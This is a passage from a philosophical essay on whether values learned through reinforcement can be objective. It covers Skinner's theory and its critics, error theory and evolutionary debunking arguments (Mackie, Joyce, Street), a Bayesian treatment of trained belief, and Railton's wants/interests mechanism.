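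This is convincing for food, since eating would still reinforce a hunger striker even if he sincerely believes that he should not eat. It is much less convincing for justice. Rottschaefer gives no evidence that justice makes behaviour more likely in every society, and if justice takes a different form in each, the most serious disagreements will be about the form. Sugar probably reinforces people everywhere too, and revenge may well do so, but few of us would count revenge as a human value.

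Rottschaefer's account also has a deeper problem, because he explains reinforcement in two ways. He defines a positive reinforcer by its effect on behaviour, as Skinner does. But he also says that a reinforcing effect is a state in which the organism functions well, or which helps it to function well and survive. A cigarette fits the first definition, since nicotine makes smoking more likely, but it damages the smoker's lungs. Long-term consequences matter more to her health than immediate ones, as Rottschaefer might answer, but lung cancer in thirty years has little effect on how often she smokes today. So either cigarettes are good for smokers, or psychologists need to know more than what reinforces people to know what is good for them.

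### Moore's open question

Moore argued that "good" cannot be defined in terms of any natural property. Nobody who understands the word "bachelor" can seriously ask whether a bachelor is unmarried, because "bachelor" means "unmarried man". But a smoker can know that cigarettes reinforce her smoking and still ask whether they are good. Since her question is open, Moore would say that "good" does not mean "reinforcing". He thought the same test would rule out defining "good" as pleasure, survival or anything else that a science could study.

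The philosopher Max Hocutt, who defended a theory like Skinner's, replied that Moore's argument depends on an ambiguity in the word "meaning". Two expressions can have different connotations and still apply to the same things. An ancient Greek could have understood the word "lightning" and still wondered whether lightning was an electrical discharge, which it was. If Skinner's claim is about which things are good, and not about what people have in mind when they say "good", then an open question does not refute it.

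This is a good reply, but Skinner's claim still needs evidence. We believe that lightning is an electrical discharge because discharges explain the flash, the thunder and the burnt trees. The claim that good things and reinforcers are identical would need similar support, and smoking is evidence against it. Many smokers say that smoking is bad for them while it continues to reinforce them, and it isn't obvious that they are mistaken.

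Marion Steininger raised a version of Moore's objection against Rottschaefer. Rottschaefer replied that we should compare a theory like Skinner's with utilitarian and Kantian theories by how well each explains what we value and how we could know it. This seems fair, although he admitted that he had not yet shown that such a theory would do better.

### The sadist

Suppose a man tortures people, and their screams make him more likely to do it again. Their pain is then a positive reinforcer for him, so on Skinner's theory it seems to be good. Three philosophers put this case to Skinner in the 1970s. Hocutt accepted that what is good varies from person to person, and thought Skinner agreed. George Graham doubted that Skinner could avoid this relativism. Gilbert Fulmer, who used Caligula as his example, was sure that Skinner could not.

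Hocutt distinguishes what is good from what is morally good, which makes his position less shocking than it sounds. Roughly, an act is morally good if other people in the society find it reinforcing to encourage it. Torture may be good for the sadist, but his neighbours gain nothing by encouraging him, so it is not morally good. However, this makes morality depend on what the neighbours find reinforcing. If a crowd enjoys watching prisoners die and cheers the man who kills them, the killing would seem to be morally good on Hocutt's account.

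Rottschaefer thinks all three misread Skinner. They treat positive reinforcement as pleasure, and they consider what reinforces individuals and societies but not what reinforces the species.

The point about pleasure does not help, because the screams are still reinforcers if we describe only how the sadist's behaviour changes and leave out his enjoyment. If anything, the case gets worse, since he might come to torture people without enjoying it.

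The appeal to the species is more promising. If friendship, safety and health are good for everyone, then torture destroys things that are good for the victims, whatever the sadist thinks. Rottschaefer says that such values would support at least a provisional prohibition on mutilating people. But the sadist may agree that safety is good for his victims, and according to the theory their screams are still good for him. To show that he should stop, Rottschaefer needs a reason why shared reinforcers outrank unusual ones. Being shared isn't enough. If it were, a person who loved an obscure kind of music would have reason to give it up for something more popular.

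Rottschaefer denies that an ethical theory has to settle such conflicts. He says that people also need practical moral knowledge about the persons, goals and circumstances involved, which no theory can replace. That is reasonable for a doctor choosing between her health and her work. But whether Caligula has any reason to stop is a more basic question, and a theory that leaves it open has the same gap as weak objectivity.

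### Whether "reinforcing" means anything

Chomsky (1971), in *The Case Against B.F. Skinner*, objects to Skinner's use of the word "reinforcing". Skinner had translated "You should read *David Copperfield*" as a prediction that reading it will reinforce you. Chomsky doubts that Skinner is using the word in its laboratory sense, and suspects that he only means you will like or enjoy the book. In that case Skinner has replaced an ordinary word with a technical-sounding one, and what psychologists have learned from rats and pigeons doesn't apply. Chomsky concludes that such claims are false if we take "reinforce" literally and empty otherwise.

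A related worry is that the theory is circular. If we identify a value by the behaviour it increases, and identify the behaviour by the value it aims at, we can never be wrong. Rottschaefer answers that we can measure the behaviour first. A psychologist can record how often someone reads novels, see whether the rate goes up after they read *David Copperfield*, and look for independent signs that the book was reinforcing, such as what the reader says about it.

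Chomsky therefore goes too far when he says that such claims are gibberish if read literally. He insists, for example, that someone who calls a hobby reinforcing cannot mean that it makes the behaviour leading to it more likely. But a woman who loves chess probably goes to the chess club more often because of what happens there. Cushman also describes studies of approval and the brain which suggest that praise can be a reinforcer in a fairly literal sense.

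His objection has more force against the claim that reinforcement is the same as goodness. A trashy thriller may keep people reading later into the night than *David Copperfield*, and make them more likely to buy another. A reader may learn a great deal from a difficult book and not want to read anything like it again. If "should" predicts reinforcement in the literal sense, many of our recommendations are wrong. To defend them, we would have to count learning as reinforcing even when it does not change how often people read, and then Chomsky's charge of emptiness would be correct.

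Chomsky makes a similar point about persuasion. Skinner thought that we change people's minds partly by pointing to things associated with good consequences. Chomsky replies that an argument would then be just as persuasive with its steps in random order. A rational person who gives up smoking because of what her doctor says has noticed that the conclusion follows from the evidence. If the child comes to think that lying is wrong because someone gave her a good argument, we cannot learn what made the argument good from a list of the reinforcers involved.

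### Using survival to settle disputes

Skinner could try to deal with the sadist and with cigarettes by appealing to survival. A culture that encouraged torture might not last long. Ruiz and Roche describe two objections from within behaviourism to this strategy.

The first comes from G. E. Zuriff, who argued in 1987 that Skinner's theory does not justify his appeal to survival. If good things are reinforcers, then the survival of a culture is good for a group only if it reinforces the group's members, and for many groups it does not. A celibate religious community, for example, might care more about living as God wants than about whether anyone will be living that way in two hundred years. Skinner cannot show that they are wrong by pointing out that their practices threaten their survival, since the value of survival is what they dispute.

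Skinner would presumably answer that cultures which do not persuade their members to work for survival are less likely to survive. This is a plausible prediction, but the community could accept it without changing anything.

Rottschaefer has a better answer. He argues that survival is necessary for almost everything else people find reinforcing, so anyone who values anything has some reason to care about it. This works well for a person's own survival, and for the survival of the people and institutions they rely on. It does not show why they should care what happens to their culture after they die, which is the question Skinner said had no good answer.

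Rottschaefer also says that Skinner meant much more by survival than continued existence. A surviving culture, in this sense, has civil order, medical care, a healthy environment and institutions of learning. But Skinner said in 1953 that a group might survive only through slavery, so he cannot always have meant survival in this richer sense. If we define survival to include medical care and learning, more people will agree that it is good, but only because the definition now includes things they already value.

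The behaviourist John Staddon objected in 2004 that nobody can predict which practices will help a culture to survive. His example is smoking. A study of the Czech Republic, sponsored by the tobacco company Philip Morris, reported that each smoker's early death saves the state $1,227 in health care, housing and pensions. Staddon speculates that a society that encouraged smoking, and so had people who lived short but productive lives, might do better in the long run than one that had to support many unproductive old people.

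Skinner acknowledged this problem in 1953, writing that a designer of cultures must be able to estimate survival value and that this is a very serious difficulty. He was not sure that happy people are the most likely to survive, or that a secure population would remain inventive. His solution was to keep experimenting and to avoid treating any practice as right in all circumstances. This only reduces the difficulty, because an experiment on the survival of a culture could take centuries.

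Staddon's argument limits the use of survival as a guide, but it does not refute the claim that survival is what makes a culture good. There could be a fact about which practices will last even if nobody can discover it in time. The Czech figure is also weak evidence about survival, since it measures a saving in the state's budget. The smoking example is more damaging to the survival claim if we suppose the prediction is certain. If scientists proved that encouraging smoking would help a culture last another thousand years, most of us would still doubt that governments should hand out cigarettes, and it would be odd to say we had misunderstood the proof.

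### What reinforcement gives us reason to do

Most people who hear that rain is coming already want to stay dry, and we naturally take this desire to be their reason for carrying an umbrella. The umbrella example can therefore make it look easy to get from facts about reinforcement to advice. Rottschaefer insists that reinforcement is something else, since a thing can reinforce our behaviour without pleasing us. Suppose that each time a woman presses a button, a device in her brain makes her more likely to press it again. She does not enjoy pressing it, does not want to press it, and gets nothing from it. Pressing the button has a reinforcing consequence in the technical sense, but it is hard to see what reason she has to continue.

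Rottschaefer makes the objectivity of values easier to defend by separating reinforcement from feelings, beliefs and choices, but he also removes most of what might have made reinforcers matter to the people they affect. He can restore some of it by saying that reinforcers help people function well. In that case, people have reason to value something because it helps them function well, and the fact that it reinforces their behaviour is at best evidence that it is good for them.

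Suppose the truthful child grows up and has to decide whether to raise her own daughter to be honest. Skinner's science can predict how praise and scolding will affect the girl, how other people are likely to treat her if she lies, and perhaps whether a society of liars would collapse. But what will reinforce her daughter depends partly on how she raises her, so she cannot find out her daughter's values first and then choose the upbringing that fits them. She has to decide which of the predicted consequences matter. An error theorist could accept all of Skinner's predictions and still deny that any of them gives her a reason to prefer honesty.

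## Whether an origin in reinforcement shows that values are illusions

A person who learns that reward and punishment produced her values might conclude that nothing is really good or bad and that her values are illusions, or only that she cannot tell which of her values are correct, if any are. The philosopher Richard Joyce calls an argument for the first kind of conclusion "truth debunking" and an argument for the second "justification debunking", as Sinclair explains in *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*.

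A belief can be unjustified without being false. The two are easy to confuse because either would shake the truthful child's confidence that lying is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone could believe in objective moral truths and still hold that nobody is ever justified in a moral judgement. The child might then be right that lying is wrong, but only by luck. To show that she is wrong, the sceptic has to argue about whether the world contains moral truths, not only about how she came to her belief.

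### Mackie's case against objective values

J. L. Mackie gave the best-known defence of error theory in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). He thought that people who call an act wrong are partly claiming that people should avoid it whatever anyone wants. He also thought that nothing in the world has that kind of authority. The error theorist is like an atheist, who agrees that believers are trying to state truths about God but thinks that God does not exist.

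Mackie's argument from relativity starts from the differences between moral codes. He knew that disagreement proves little by itself, since scientists disagree too. But scientists usually disagree because they draw speculative conclusions from too little evidence, while moral disagreements seem to reflect different ways of life. Mackie suggested that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the other way round. He found this more plausible than the idea that some societies perceive objective values clearly while others have a badly distorted view of them. Reinforcement would explain how a way of life shapes people's convictions, because parents mostly praise children for following custom.

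Defenders of objective values reply that societies may share basic principles and apply them in different circumstances. Mackie answered that people seldom reach moral judgements by applying principles. He thought that things usually just strike people as right or wrong, and that people differ in what strikes them that way. His argument depends on which explanation is best, so its strength varies by case, and it works better for monogamy than for a rule against betraying one's friends.

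Mackie's argument from queerness is more general. Objective values would be unlike anything else we know of, because knowing about one would be enough to tell a person what to do and move her to do it. Mackie compared them to Plato's Form of the Good, which nobody could know without pursuing it. We would also need a special faculty to detect them, and an act's natural features would have to be linked to its moral ones in a peculiar way. We say that an act is wrong *because* it is cruel, but this "because" doesn't seem to express a logical connection or an ordinary causal one. Mackie thought it much simpler to say that the act is cruel and that people respond to cruelty with disapproval.

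A realist can remove some of the strangeness by giving up the claim about motivation. The clever liar may then have a reason to be honest that he ignores. That reason would apply to him whatever he wants, and philosophers still disagree about whether such a reason is too strange to believe in.

The argument does not apply to weakly objective values. Laura's mistake about the bluefin tuna depends only on her other judgements and some ordinary facts about fish. Mackie would say that people claim more authority than this when they use moral language, but it is doubtful that they claim as much as he thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it radically unclear how far common sense treats moral facts as objective. For example, people seem unwilling to defer to experts about morality, though we would expect them to if they thought of it as they think of chemistry.

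Mackie also had to explain why so many people believe in objective values if there are none. His answer, taken from David Hume, was that we project our attitudes onto the things that arouse them. Someone disgusted by a fungus may come to think of foulness as a quality of the fungus. Moral attitudes come largely from other people, who press us to behave in certain ways. We internalise this pressure and then apply it to others. Mackie's account adds to Foot's suggestion that stern teaching makes the child feel she *must* own up. It explains why the *must* seems to come from the act once it no longer seems to come from anybody.

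Reinforcement is a believable explanation of how values could seem objective if they were not, but this isn't evidence that they are illusions. Similarly, a psychologist can explain why frightened people see snakes that aren't there, but some of the snakes people see are real.

### Explaining values away

Sommers and Rosenberg (2003), in *Darwin's nihilistic idea*, tried to derive nihilism more directly from an explanation of moral beliefs. In a passage quoted in Secular Frontier's *Alex Rosenberg’s 2012 Argument for Nihilism* (2013), they say that blind variation and natural selection best explain why we have our ethical beliefs, and that this explanation does not require anything to make the beliefs true. They call it uncontroversial that if our best theory of why people believe something does not require it to be true, there are no grounds to believe it.

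In his 2012 book, Rosenberg makes a similar case from the premises that nearly everyone in every culture endorses most of the same core moral principles and that these principles significantly affect survival and reproduction. His appeal to moral agreement is a little surprising, because Mackie, another nihilist, argued from moral disagreement. Each may be right about part of morality, but a nihilist who uses both arguments needs to specify which part each argument covers.

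According to this argument, the best explanation of why the truthful child thinks lying is wrong is that she was praised and scolded and has an inborn dislike of other people's distress. This explanation doesn't require lying to be wrong, so she would have no grounds to think it is.

Even if this were right, it would not establish nihilism. Nobody has grounds to believe that the number of stars in the galaxy is even, but it may be. As Secular Frontier observes, someone could accept Rosenberg's premises and be a sceptic, who thinks there are moral truths but we cannot know which they are, or a naturalist, who thinks moral facts are a kind of natural fact.

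The principle also seems to be false. Sinclair points out that he is justified in believing that the sun will rise tomorrow, even though tomorrow's sunrise plays no part in explaining why he believes it. In another of his examples, Jo believes that the water in the pipes has frozen. We could explain her belief by mentioning only H<sub>2</sub>O and never water, but that would not undermine her belief, because water is H<sub>2</sub>O. Similarly, if the wrongness of a lie consists in the harm it does, then a theory that mentions the harm may already include what makes the child's belief true, even without the word "wrong". Sommers and Rosenberg would have to show that wrongness does not consist in anything like harm, and their principle does not help them do that.

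Similar arguments come up in debates about the minds of language models. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) discusses the claim that a model cannot really be reasoning, because its training to predict the next piece of text already explains what it writes. The paper replies that an explanation from training makes another explanation unnecessary only if the two compete and the one from training is better. Often they do not compete, since a model could have learned to reason while learning to predict text. They plausibly do compete when a model describes conscious experience, since a model trained on human descriptions of experience could produce such descriptions without having any experiences. The same test applies to the child. Her parents' praise explains her belief, but while being praised she may have learned to notice what lies do to people.

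Sommers and Rosenberg did not expect nihilism to make people behave badly. In a passage reproduced in Synthetic Zero's *Darwin's Nihilistic Idea?* (2014), they say that our moral dispositions are so deep that most of us couldn't persistently be mean even if we tried. In *If Nothing Matters* (2017), Kahane thinks it very unlikely that life would go on as before if we came to believe fully in nihilism. His worry seems more serious for values that come mainly from upbringing, because these may be less firmly fixed than dispositions older than our species. But neither prediction is evidence about whether nihilism is true.

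### Joyce's pill

Joyce's best-known argument, from 2006, is about justification. In his example, one pill makes people believe that Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo, and another makes them believe that he won. You have long believed, correctly, that he lost, and then you discover that someone once slipped you the first pill. Joyce says this discovery is enough to put your belief on the "dubious list" until you find independent evidence, though it does not show that the belief is false.

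Natural selection probably did not give anyone a complete set of moral beliefs, so the pill may seem a poor comparison. Joyce therefore describes another, which makes people form beliefs about Napoleon but leaves the details to random triggers in their surroundings. Those beliefs would be dubious too. This version is closer to the truthful child's situation, because evolution may have made her ready to think in terms of moral requirements, and her parents then did much to settle what those requirements were.

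Joyce also explains why evolution would have made us believe in requirements. According to a set of lecture notes on his argument, *The Evolutionary Argument for Nihilism* (2022), he thinks a desire to help others would have been unreliable alone, because it can give way to other desires, distraction or exhaustion. Someone who believes she *has* to help will do it more steadily. Natural selection would therefore have favoured the belief whether or not anyone really has to do anything.

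Parents also have a motive to teach a child that lying is forbidden. If she is honest only because she likes to please them, she will lie when she wants something else more. Her belief that lying is forbidden would benefit them just as much if nothing were actually forbidden.

Someone who has taken the Napoleon pill can check their belief against library books, which the pill did not affect, but the child would have to check hers against grounds that came largely from the same upbringing as the belief.

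### Street's dilemma

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Sharon Street (2006) argues against realism about value, the view that some evaluative truths are stance-independent. She starts from the claim that natural selection has enormously influenced what we value. People almost everywhere think that they should protect their own lives, do more for their children than for strangers, and return favours. If we had evolved more like lions, males might often have felt that killing another male's offspring was called for, and our considered moral views would presumably have been different too. Realists have to say how this influence relates to the evaluative truths they believe in.

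Realists about value might say that evolution's influence on our values has no relation to the objective truth about what is valuable. In that case, Street says, letting evolution shape our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We could arrive by chance, but we could end up in so many other places that we have probably missed it.

People can change their values by reflecting on them, and over thousands of years they have rejected many. Street agrees that reflection has changed what we value, but she points out that we can assess some of our values only by relying on others. If they all came from a process that had nothing to do with the truth, the values we use to judge are as suspect as the ones we are judging.

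The other option for realists is to say that natural selection tracked the truth. On this view, our ancestors benefited from being able to see what they had reason to do, much as they benefited from being able to see predators. Street compares this with what she calls the adaptive link account. A reflex that pulls your hand away from a hot surface is useful because of the movement it causes. A judgement such as "she helped me, so I should help her" could have been useful in the same way, because it led people to return favours, and returning favours benefited them.

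Street thinks the adaptive link account is better partly because it is simpler, since it explains our values without assuming any independent evaluative truths. It is also clearer. Noticing a fire helps because it might burn you, but a moral truth can't physically harm anyone, so it is hard to see why noticing one would help. The adaptive link account also explains more, including the widespread tendency to care less about people outside our own group. Our ancestors may have had this tendency because the people they favoured were more likely to be relatives, or to return the help. Many of us now think the tendency is a mistake, so we can't explain it by saying that our ancestors saw that it was right.

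Naturalists might avoid the dilemma by identifying evaluative facts with natural facts, which our ancestors could have benefited from noticing. Street replies that the problem arises again, because we have to use our values to decide which natural facts are the evaluative ones. Artiga (2015) defends the tracking account in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, arguing that the three main objections to it are flawed.

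Street rejects nihilism because she thinks it far-fetched that most of our evaluative judgements are mistaken. She concludes that we should instead give up realism and accept that value depends on the attitudes of those who value things.

### From natural selection to upbringing

Debunking arguments can appeal directly to upbringing. Street herself says that differences in people's full moral judgements probably have more to do with influences like culture or upbringing than with genes. On her account, natural selection mainly shaped simpler tendencies, such as feeling that a favour calls for a favour. Reinforcement could explain much of how full moral judgements developed from there. Sinclair notes that the debunker's main premise, that we can explain moral judgements without assuming they are true, does not have to come from evolution, and that sociological explanations might support it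 instead.

Street's dilemma then applies to what parents reward. If what they reward has nothing to do with what is right, the child's belief about lying is correct only by luck. One could reply that parents praise honesty because it is right, but a simpler explanation is that they dislike being deceived.

Reinforcement, however, is much faster than natural selection, which works over generations and can only act on what affects reproduction. A lineage that did not care about its young would die out, but a household can teach a child almost anything for a few years. The sceptic's claim that the process could have gone the other way is therefore more plausible for upbringing than for evolution, within the limits set by the child's inborn likes and dislikes.

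Training is also more varied than natural selection, which shaped all of us and so leaves no one unaffected whose values we could compare with ours. A child whose parents taught her to admire revenge may befriend one whose parents taught her to forgive. She will notice that they each believe what their own parents taught them, which is a small example of what Mackie's argument from relativity describes. She may also notice that they agree about something even though their parents wanted quite different things from them, and that agreement is harder to dismiss as a product of training.

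Finally, people can correct a training while it is still going on. Parents, unlike natural selection, sometimes respond to arguments, and the child may face consequences of her values that her parents did not arrange. Street could say that parents who revise what they reward are using values they got from their own parents. But the contamination differs from one source to another. A father may want obedience, a teacher accuracy and a friend loyalty, and a child can use what she learned from one of them to question what she learned from another, although this will not help her correct a mistake that all of them share.

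### How much doubt is reasonable

We can make the sceptic's argument more precise with Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. Let T be the claim that lying is wrong, and let B be the fact that the child's training left her believing it. Then

P(T | B) = P(B | T) × P(T) / [P(B | T) × P(T) + P(B | not T) × P(not T)]

Here P(T) is the probability that lying is wrong, leaving aside the fact that she believes it. P(B | T) is the probability that her training would instil the belief if lying is wrong, and P(B | not T) is the probability that it would if lying is not wrong.

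Suppose P(T), the probability that the act is wrong, is 0.5, and her parents would have produced her belief that it is wrong (B) with probability 0.9 whether or not it is. Then P(T | B) is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.45), which is still 0.5, so her conviction is no evidence that the act is wrong. But suppose parents are less likely to teach children that an act is wrong when it isn't, so that P(B | not T) is 0.3. Then P(T | B) is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 0.75.

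| P(T) | P(B given T) | P(B given not T) | P(T given B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.05 |

The first row is the sceptic's case. If the child had been 95% sure that lying is wrong only because it seemed obvious, she should now be much less sure. But she has no reason to go below 50% unless her training was anti-reliable, as in the third row, or she started with a lower probability, as in the fourth.

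Joyce tries to show that our moral beliefs are probably false. In his example, John is paranoid and would think that Sally was out to get him whatever she did. We conclude that he is probably wrong, but only because we also know that very few people are out to get anyone. Joyce needs a similar reason to think that moral requirements are unlikely to exist. According to *The Evolutionary Argument for Nihilism*, he ends up relying on a version of Gilbert Harman's argument that we do not need moral facts to explain what we observe. If that argument works, it supports nihilism by itself, and the evolutionary story adds no further support. The same is true of reinforcement. If Mackie has persuaded someone to start with a probability of 0.05 that objective values exist, learning about her upbringing does not change that probability.

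Street's claim that most of our evaluative judgements would be off track relies on a different kind of low starting point. Suppose there are ten incompatible views about when lying is acceptable, one of which is true, and each is equally likely to be the true one. If the child's training had nothing to do with the truth, her view has a 90% chance of being wrong. That is worse than the first row of the table, but it isn't nihilism, because if her view is wrong, one of the other nine is right.

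The same arithmetic shows why varied training matters. Suppose two people come from unconnected homes, and each has a 0.9 chance of believing that lying is wrong if T is true and a 0.3 chance if T is false. If both believe it, the evidence favours T by 9 to 1, and the probability of T rises to 0.9. If their parents all learned from the same preacher, the second belief adds much less evidence.

The child still has to choose a value for P(T) without relying on her trained conviction, and it is not obvious what else she could base it on. The numbers here are only illustrations, and nobody knows the real ones for moral beliefs.

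### Truths that could not have been otherwise

P(B | not T) also raises a difficulty. Many philosophers think that the most basic moral truths, if there are any, could not have been otherwise. If cruelty for fun is wrong in every possible world, it seems to make no sense to ask what the child would have believed if such cruelty had been all right, just as it seems to make no sense to ask what she would have believed if 7 had been even.

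We can answer this by treating the probabilities as measures of a person's uncertainty. The number 2,021 is 43 × 47, so it could not have been prime, but someone who has not worked this out may think it equally likely to be prime or not. If she learns that her teacher decided what to tell her by tossing a coin, she should see that the teacher's word is worthless as evidence. The child can be unsure about lying in the same way.

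The difficulty does not arise for particular judgements. Sinclair judges that Jones's act of torture is wrong, partly because it causes unwanted agony. If the act had not been wrong, he says, it would not have caused the agony, and he would not have judged it wrong. His judgement therefore depends on the moral facts as it should, assuming the agony is what makes the act wrong.

The sceptic can also ask how easily the *belief* could have been different, rather than what would have happened if the truth had been different. This question gives different results for evolution and upbringing. Creatures like us may have been very unlikely to evolve without caring about their children. But the truthful child might have believed something else about white lies if she had grown up next door, so even if her belief is a necessary truth, she was lucky to end up with it.

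### Mathematics and perception

If these arguments work against moral beliefs, they may work against all our other beliefs. Our eyes and our ability to count are also products of evolution, and most people learned their multiplication tables from teachers who rewarded right answers. A child could have learned that 7 × 8 is 54 if her teacher had rewarded that answer.

An evolutionary origin doesn't seem to make perception an illusion. Street accepts that evolution made us good at noticing fires and predators, because we can't explain why this was useful without mentioning actual fires and predators. On Joyce's view, as Sinclair describes it, the ability to think about boulders helped our ancestors because it let them keep track of where boulders were, while the ability to make moral judgements helped them because of how it made them behave.

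Learning a belief through reinforcement does not make it an illusion, since children learn the multiplication tables that way. Teachers reward the answer 56 for 7 × 8 because it is right, and if they all switched to 54, people would soon notice the error when they tiled a floor. Whether we can trust a trained belief therefore depends on why the trainers reward it. To argue that the value a child places on honesty is an illusion, a sceptic has to claim not only that her parents praised honesty, but that they would have praised it just as much if there were nothing right about it.

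Pure mathematics is harder to defend than perception. Someone who sees two lions go into a cave and one come out is safer believing that one is still inside. But we can explain why that belief is useful by talking about lions, without assuming that there are any facts about numbers. If this does not undermine arithmetic, then being able to explain a belief without assuming its truth is not enough to undermine morality. A debunker might accept doubts about both, but most people are surer of arithmetic than of any premise in the debunker's argument.

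Reasons for belief are perhaps the most awkward case. According to *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a common response to Street is that her argument would count equally against realism about what we have reason to believe. Many philosophers who could accept that reasons for action depend on our attitudes find it absurd to say the same of reasons for belief.

### Third-factor replies

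Some realists answer Street by finding something that explains both our values and why they are correct. David Enoch assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Natural selection pushed our ancestors towards valuing what helped them survive, so on the whole it pushed them towards valuing things that are good. In Erik Wielenberg's example, anyone who can think that she has rights has a fairly sophisticated mind, and such a mind is enough to give her rights. So when she thinks that she has rights, she is correct, although the rights did not cause her belief.

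Street thought that a realist who accepts any relation between evolution and value must say that evolution tracked the truth. Enoch and Wielenberg do not have to say this, because on their accounts moral facts do not explain anyone's beliefs. *Reason monolithism* (2023) finds that T. M. Scanlon's version of realism does not require this claim either, but that it faces another form of Street's dilemma.

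For the truthful child, the third factor could be harm. Her parents scold her for lying because lies hurt people and make it harder for them to trust one another, and lying is wrong for the same reasons. If lies were harmless, they would not be wrong, and her parents would probably not scold her for them. This is one way to justify using 0.3 rather than 0.9 for P(B | not T).

The obvious objection is that this reply assumes what is in question. The sceptic doubted whether the child's training could show her what is right, and the reply assumes that hurting people is wrong, which she learned from the same training. Sinclair defends this kind of reply. Anyone who claims that our moral beliefs would be the same whatever the moral truth was has to show it, and we may suppose that some moral claim is true to test whether they would be. It would be circular to use the moral claim to explain why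 people hold their beliefs, but here we are using it only to test the sceptic's claim.

This seems right as far as it goes. The debunker said that an origin like this leaves our beliefs unconnected to the truth, and a third-factor account describes how they could be connected. But it gives the child little reassurance. A boy who grows up in a sect that trains its members to obey their leader can say that the leader rewards obedience because it holds the community together, and that obedience is right for the same reason. His account has the same structure as hers. If we think hers is better, it is because we agree with her about harm and disagree with him about community, and his upbringing taught him to disagree with us.

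The reply is also harder to apply to upbringing than to evolution. Enoch needs only one assumption about value, because natural selection always favours whatever helps creatures to survive and reproduce. Parents reward and punish for many reasons. The same mother may scold her daughter for lying about the vase, because lies destroy trust, and for telling her grandmother what she really thinks of the soup, because it is embarrassing. Harm may both explain and justify the first scolding, but the second needs a separate defence.

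### Whether nihilism undermines itself

Some philosophers reply that nihilists defeat themselves. If there are no reasons to do anything because reasons would be too strange to exist, it is hard to see how there could be reasons to *believe* anything, including nihilism. Someone who sees smoke has a reason to believe there is a fire, even if she badly wants there not to be one. That reason seems to have the same kind of authority that Mackie found too queer to accept in morality. Sommers and Rosenberg have a similar problem. They rely on respect for evidence when they tell us which beliefs we have grounds for, and schools and laboratories instil that respect with a good deal of praise and criticism.

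A nihilist about all reasons could accept without contradiction that nobody has any reason to believe nihilism, because a claim can be true even if nobody has a reason to believe it. But he could not also tell others that they ought to accept nihilism because of his arguments.

Most error theorists want to reject moral reasons but keep reasons for belief, so they have to explain the difference. They might say that reasons for belief depend on our aims, so that smoke is a reason to believe in fire for anyone who wants to know whether something is burning. There is nothing queer about that. But the truthful child can say something similar about honesty. She cares about her friends and wants them to be able to rely on her, and she can be wrong about what that requires. If an aim is enough to give someone a reason to believe what the evidence supports, error theorists will find it hard to explain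 why hers is not enough to give her a reason to tell the truth.

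## When reinforcement tracks what is good for someone

The truthful child wants her friends to be able to rely on her, which may give her a reason to be honest, but her parents could perhaps have given her other aims. She may wonder whether her friends' trust is good for her or whether she has only learned to want it. She would have an answer if her upbringing had taught her to want things *because* they were good for her.

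### Lonnie and the milk

The philosopher Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), explains how reinforcement could track what is good for someone. In his example, Lonnie is travelling abroad, feels miserable, and craves a glass of milk because it is familiar. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk, which is hard to digest, would make him worse. Plenty of clear liquid would soon make him feel better and even help with his homesickness.

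Railton then imagines Lonnie-Plus, who is Lonnie with complete knowledge of himself and his surroundings, unlimited imagination, and no faults in his reasoning about how to get what he wants. We ask what Lonnie-Plus would want to want if he were in Lonnie's position, not what he wants for himself. Lonnie-Plus already knows everything in a guidebook, so he has no use for one, but he might well want Lonnie to read one. He would also want Lonnie to want clear liquids.

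On Railton's account, something is good for Lonnie if it would satisfy one of his *objective interests*. Railton says that facts about Lonnie's body, his tastes and the available drinks make clear liquids good for him. Lonnie-Plus wants Lonnie to have them because he knows those facts, but his wanting this doesn't make them good for Lonnie. Similarly, a physicist who knew everything relevant about a sample of uranium might give a certain rate of decay a probability of one fifth, but her estimate would not make the probability one fifth.

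These facts include Lonnie's existing tastes and which new ones he could acquire, so what is good for him may not be entirely stance-independent. But it is at least weakly objective, because wanting the milk, however strongly, does not make it good for him. Railton compares a person's interests to her weight, which depends partly on her past choices but not on what she wants it to be.

Lonnie drinks the milk and soon feels much worse. Still craving something familiar, he sees a sign for 7-Up in a shop window and drinks two lukewarm bottles. Within a few hours his mood improves, so he buys more, and by the next morning he feels much better. The next time he falls ill abroad, he looks for 7-Up or something like it, perhaps even the mineral water he used to scorn. After several such trips he wants clear liquids whenever he feels this way and no longer likes milk, though he may never find out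 that he was dehydrated.

Railton calls this process the *wants/interests mechanism*. It gives us a reason to reject step 2 of the sceptical argument, the claim that reinforcement would have instilled the opposite value just as readily. If Lonnie's body had needed milk, he would have come to want milk through the same process. Railton also claims more than Enoch and Wielenberg, who only needed something that explains both our values and why they are correct. He thinks that what is good for Lonnie helps to explain what Lonnie comes to want.

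A sceptic might say that facts about Lonnie's body are the whole explanation and that "good for him" adds nothing. Railton's reply is like the one about water and H<sub>2</sub>O. Chemists explain reactions by an atom's valence, its capacity to combine with other atoms, even though physicists can explain valence by the atom's structure. The reply is fair if being good for Lonnie consists in facts like those about his body, as Railton thinks.

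### The conditions for tracking

Lonnie was rather lucky. He bought the 7-Up because it was familiar, and if the shop had sold familiar milkshakes, he might have had a much worse night. Railton doesn't claim that the mechanism is reliable. He says that our wants may at any time differ greatly from our interests, and people often live their whole lives without recognising some of their most fundamental interests.

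In a paper reprinted in *Facts, Values, and Norms* (2003), Railton says that a realist about value needs a good that exists whatever we think about it and that can influence our thoughts and actions when we interact with it. Whether reinforcement tracks such a good also depends on the details of the feedback.

Reinforcement tracks what is good for someone only if the reward depends on that good. Lonnie feels better because he is less dehydrated, so feeling better is a fairly good sign that he drank the right thing. If his hotel slipped a painkiller into every glass of milk, he would feel better after drinking milk and learn to want it, even as his dehydration got worse.

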